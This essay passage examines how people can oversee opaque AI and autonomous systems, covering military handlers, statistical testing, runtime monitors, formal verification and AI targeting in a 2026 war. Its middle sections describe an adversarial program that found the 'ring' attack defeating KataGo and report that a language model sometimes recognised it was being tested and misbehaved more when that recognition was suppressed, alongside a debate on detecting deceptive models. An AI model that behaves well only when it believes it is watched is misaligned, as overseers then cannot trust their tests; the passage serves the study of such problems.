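Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations are valuable to the engineers who design and repair weapons, but much less so to the soldiers who use them. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows simple rules, and a soldier mainly needs to know where it will work and where it will go wrong.

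If an opaque weapon operates unsupervised, an explanation during the mission is useless because nobody is there to read it. An explanation beforehand wouldn't be useful either, because a list of everything the weapon might encounter, from every angle and in all weather, would be endless. When someone is supervising, Wood argues, an explanation that includes the many subtle factors behind the weapon's choice will take too long to read in combat, and a shorter one will leave many of them out. He also fears that explanations would make commanders think anyone with general training could supervise any system.

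Wood instead proposes treating an opaque system like a military dog, with a dedicated handler who trains with it. He can recognise six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food that Buddy hopes is there and sniffing for food that Buddy knows is there. Describing them to a stranger would hardly help, because a stranger told that one kind is faster and more frantic wouldn't know what to compare it with. An animal psychologist might know far more about why dogs behave as they do, but would probably predict Buddy's behaviour less well than Wood would.

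Wood's example of failed teamwork is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He blames overconfidence, a poor interface and bad communication, not an opaque system. The ship's recordings later showed that the airliner was climbing, though crew members had reported that it was descending. A clearer display of its altitude might have helped the crew more than any explanation of how the ship's computers worked.

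Wood assumes that militaries act in good faith, test thoroughly and set their weapons to hold fire when in doubt. Even then, the comparison with dogs has limits, because a software update can change a weapon's behavior overnight. Handlers also learn from experience what a system usually does, but the worst failures may be ones that no handler has seen.

### What a strong record can hide

Testing can give a precise guarantee, but only for conditions like those in the tests. If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need this chance to be at most 5%, which takes about

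n = 3/p

trials in a row without a failure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this to driving. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was at least as safe. Strictly speaking, a significant software change would restart the count.

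No number of test miles would protect the car from someone who looked for conditions the tests hadn't covered. The best example comes from Go. KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, had learned from millions of games against itself, and players had used it for years. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then trained another program purely to find its weaknesses. By 2023 this opponent was winning over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in the ordinary sense. It got KataGo to join its stones in a large ring, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't seem to detect the danger until it was too late.

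The trick was simple enough for people to copy. In February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research group, reportedly won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. Developers trained KataGo on positions involving the trick, but researchers reported in 2024 that new opponents could still beat every defence they tested.

A determined search for failures revealed KataGo's weakness. An overseer who had trusted its record would have been badly wrong, and explanations of its ordinary moves would probably not have exposed the problem either, because nobody knew to ask about rings. The case supports paying people to attack a system before its release more than it supports requiring the system to explain itself.

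### Looking inside for what tests miss

A test is also misleading if the system recognises it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Language models can pick up signs of a test without anyone programming them to. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. That experiment required access to the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

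Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, built a broader case for interpretability on this worry in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A deceptive model might behave well when watched, so he wanted something like a medical scan that could find the problem inside it. He hoped that such methods would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

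A month later Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, in effect a reply. He argued that current tools miss part of what happens inside a network and that researchers cannot know whether they have found everything. So although finding a deceptive thought is evidence of deception, failing to find one is only weak evidence of honesty. He was equally doubtful that behavioural testing could be highly reliable, and he still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

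Their positions later moved closer together. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards methods that help with specific safety problems. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still valued interpretability for what it might reveal about situations that nobody can test, but he listed it alongside better training, monitoring of models in use, and legislation.

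The mixed results of the 2026 tools that translate a model's activity into words fit Nanda's view better than Amodei's original hope. Developers could not meet a requirement to prove by internal inspection that any current model is not deceptive, but they could already meet one to inspect the model and report what they find, which would sometimes include something that testing had missed.

### Warnings, limits and automatic monitors

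Instead of giving reasons, a machine can tell its overseer how sure it is. A technique called conformal prediction makes this precise. The system gives a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", and its developers use past cases to make the set large enough that

P(the true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

With α at 5%, the set contains the truth at least 95% of the time, however opaque the system is, provided that new cases come from the same mix as past ones. But this rate is an average over all cases. Suppose 90% of driving is in clear weather, where the set is right 99% of the time, and 10% is in snow, where it is right 59% of the time. The average is still 95% (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%), so the guarantee holds even though the driver's warning system is wrong about four times in ten in snow.

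One remedy is to restrict the conditions in which a system may run, such as by keeping a self-driving car out of snow. Engineers call the permitted conditions the system's operational design domain. Restricting them can make testing far more informative, because the tests have to cover only those conditions. A delivery drone confined to one valley will encounter fewer unexpected conditions than one that can fly anywhere. The restriction fails if the system can't detect that it has left its domain, for example because someone is jamming the drone's satellite signal, or if conditions change too quickly for it to withdraw.

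An automatic monitor checks the machine's actions and takes over when one looks dangerous. Since 2014, F-16 fighters have carried a system that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted. It has saved more than ten pilots. The system works without determining whether the pilot has fainted or lost track of the horizon.

A similar monitor for cars could enforce a safe following distance. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the company Mobileye proposed

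d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

where v is the car's speed, u the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ the time the car takes to react. During that time the car might still accelerate at a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. Suppose both are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8, all in metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 39 metres. If the car keeps to it and every assumption holds, it can't hit the vehicle in front, no matter how its neural network works.

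On a wet road, b might fall to 3 and B to 4, which would raise the safe distance to 63 metres. A monitor that still assumed a dry road would leave the car 24 metres too close. The monitor would also do nothing if the sensors failed to detect the vehicle in front, because it would have no distance to check.

### Proof without understanding

In mathematics, people can be sure that a result is right without being able to explain it. OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean's core, a small piece of software, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. This check works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, and even if nobody can explain its main idea. People knew that the result was right before they had the simpler proofs that helped them understand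 it.

Someone still has to read the statement whose proof Lean has checked. If the statement defined 3-SAT wrongly, the proof would be valid but would refute a different claim. For this theorem, though, the statement is far shorter than the proof, and experts agree on what its terms mean. Once they have confirmed that it matches what they intended, it can be false only if the checker is faulty.

Driving has no statement like this. "Never hit a pedestrian" is a start, but a car could satisfy it by staying parked. A useful specification would also have to say how much risk the car may take to make a trip. It would have to define a pedestrian in terms of camera data, which nobody can do. It would need assumptions about other drivers, and some drivers will violate any assumption.

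Engineers can prove narrower claims. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified several properties of neural networks designed to stop drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each network received only five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, so the researchers could prove that it would give suitable advice for whole ranges of these numbers. The proofs don't show whether the numbers are correct. People must also be able to tell whether the proven properties are the right ones, and the study of robot specifications suggests they often can't.

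Lawful conduct in war is even harder to specify. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, which depends on what they are doing and why, and enemies disguise themselves. Commanders must also weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and there is no agreed formula for doing so. A proof could show that a weapon never fires outside a marked area, but not that everyone inside that area is a lawful target.

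### A thousand targets in a day

One objection to requiring machines to explain their decisions is that they now work too fast for anyone to read the explanations. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a test of this objection. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, an AI military system made by Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

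A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. A single overseer could not have examined them properly, even with explanations, but a military has more than one overseer. With 125 people each working an eight-hour shift, every target could get an hour of one person's attention. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war began, so we can't tell from the total how long anyone spent on each one.

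The objection is much stronger for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because the missile's speed limits the time available. In a bombing campaign, the attackers can often make more time to check each target by adding reviewers or striking fewer targets. If they leave no time, that is usually a decision about how to fight, not a limit imposed by the technology.

The causes of the strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children, are in dispute. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei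 said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The speed of the campaign therefore can't be treated as the cause of the deaths at Minab. If outdated intelligence turns out to be the main cause, a faithful account of the software's reasoning might have repeated the outdated claim. A reviewer would have needed the date of the information and a recent picture to compare it with.

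### When nobody can oversee the system effectively

Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight isn't achievable. They warn that appointing an overseer anyway can create an illusion of control, and that the overseer may be blamed for failures that are the fault of the designers or the organisation. The organisation's honest options are then to restrict the system, delay it, or accept the risk openly.

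Restricting a system can mean giving it a smaller job. Buijsman would avoid systems that propose a decision and leave a person to check it. He prefers to give the opaque system a role that lets people explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, a hospital might let a program move urgent-looking scans to the front of the queue while radiologists still read every scan and make the diagnosis.

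Delay can apply to a single action. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's analysis of the AI Act, uses the hypothetical example of a program that monitors several thousand students during an exam and can remove anyone it flags for cheating. A student can't get the lost exam back, so the analysis concludes that a person must review each removal before it happens. It accepts that some systems will have to run more slowly to allow real oversight. This is one lawyer's reading and no court has confirmed it, but the reasoning is sound wherever an action is irreversible and waiting does little harm.

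Organisations can also delay the whole system until tests or better tools are ready. Bainbridge went further and thought some processes should not be built at all. But delay can also lead to deaths. If human drivers cause 100 deaths a year in a city and an opaque system would cause 60, each year of waiting for an explanation means 40 more deaths. London's complaint about lethal prejudice applies here, provided that the figure of 60 comes from good evidence and not just the manufacturer's expectations.

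Accepting the risk openly means telling people that nobody will be able to step in, publishing the expected harm, and naming who made the decision. Airbags are a precedent, because they inflate within a fraction of a second of a crash, too fast for anyone to step in. They have saved tens of thousands of lives in the United States, but in the 1990s they also killed some children and small adults in minor, otherwise survivable crashes. Because investigators counted and published these deaths, regulators could change the rules, and manufacturers fitted airbags that inflated with less force.
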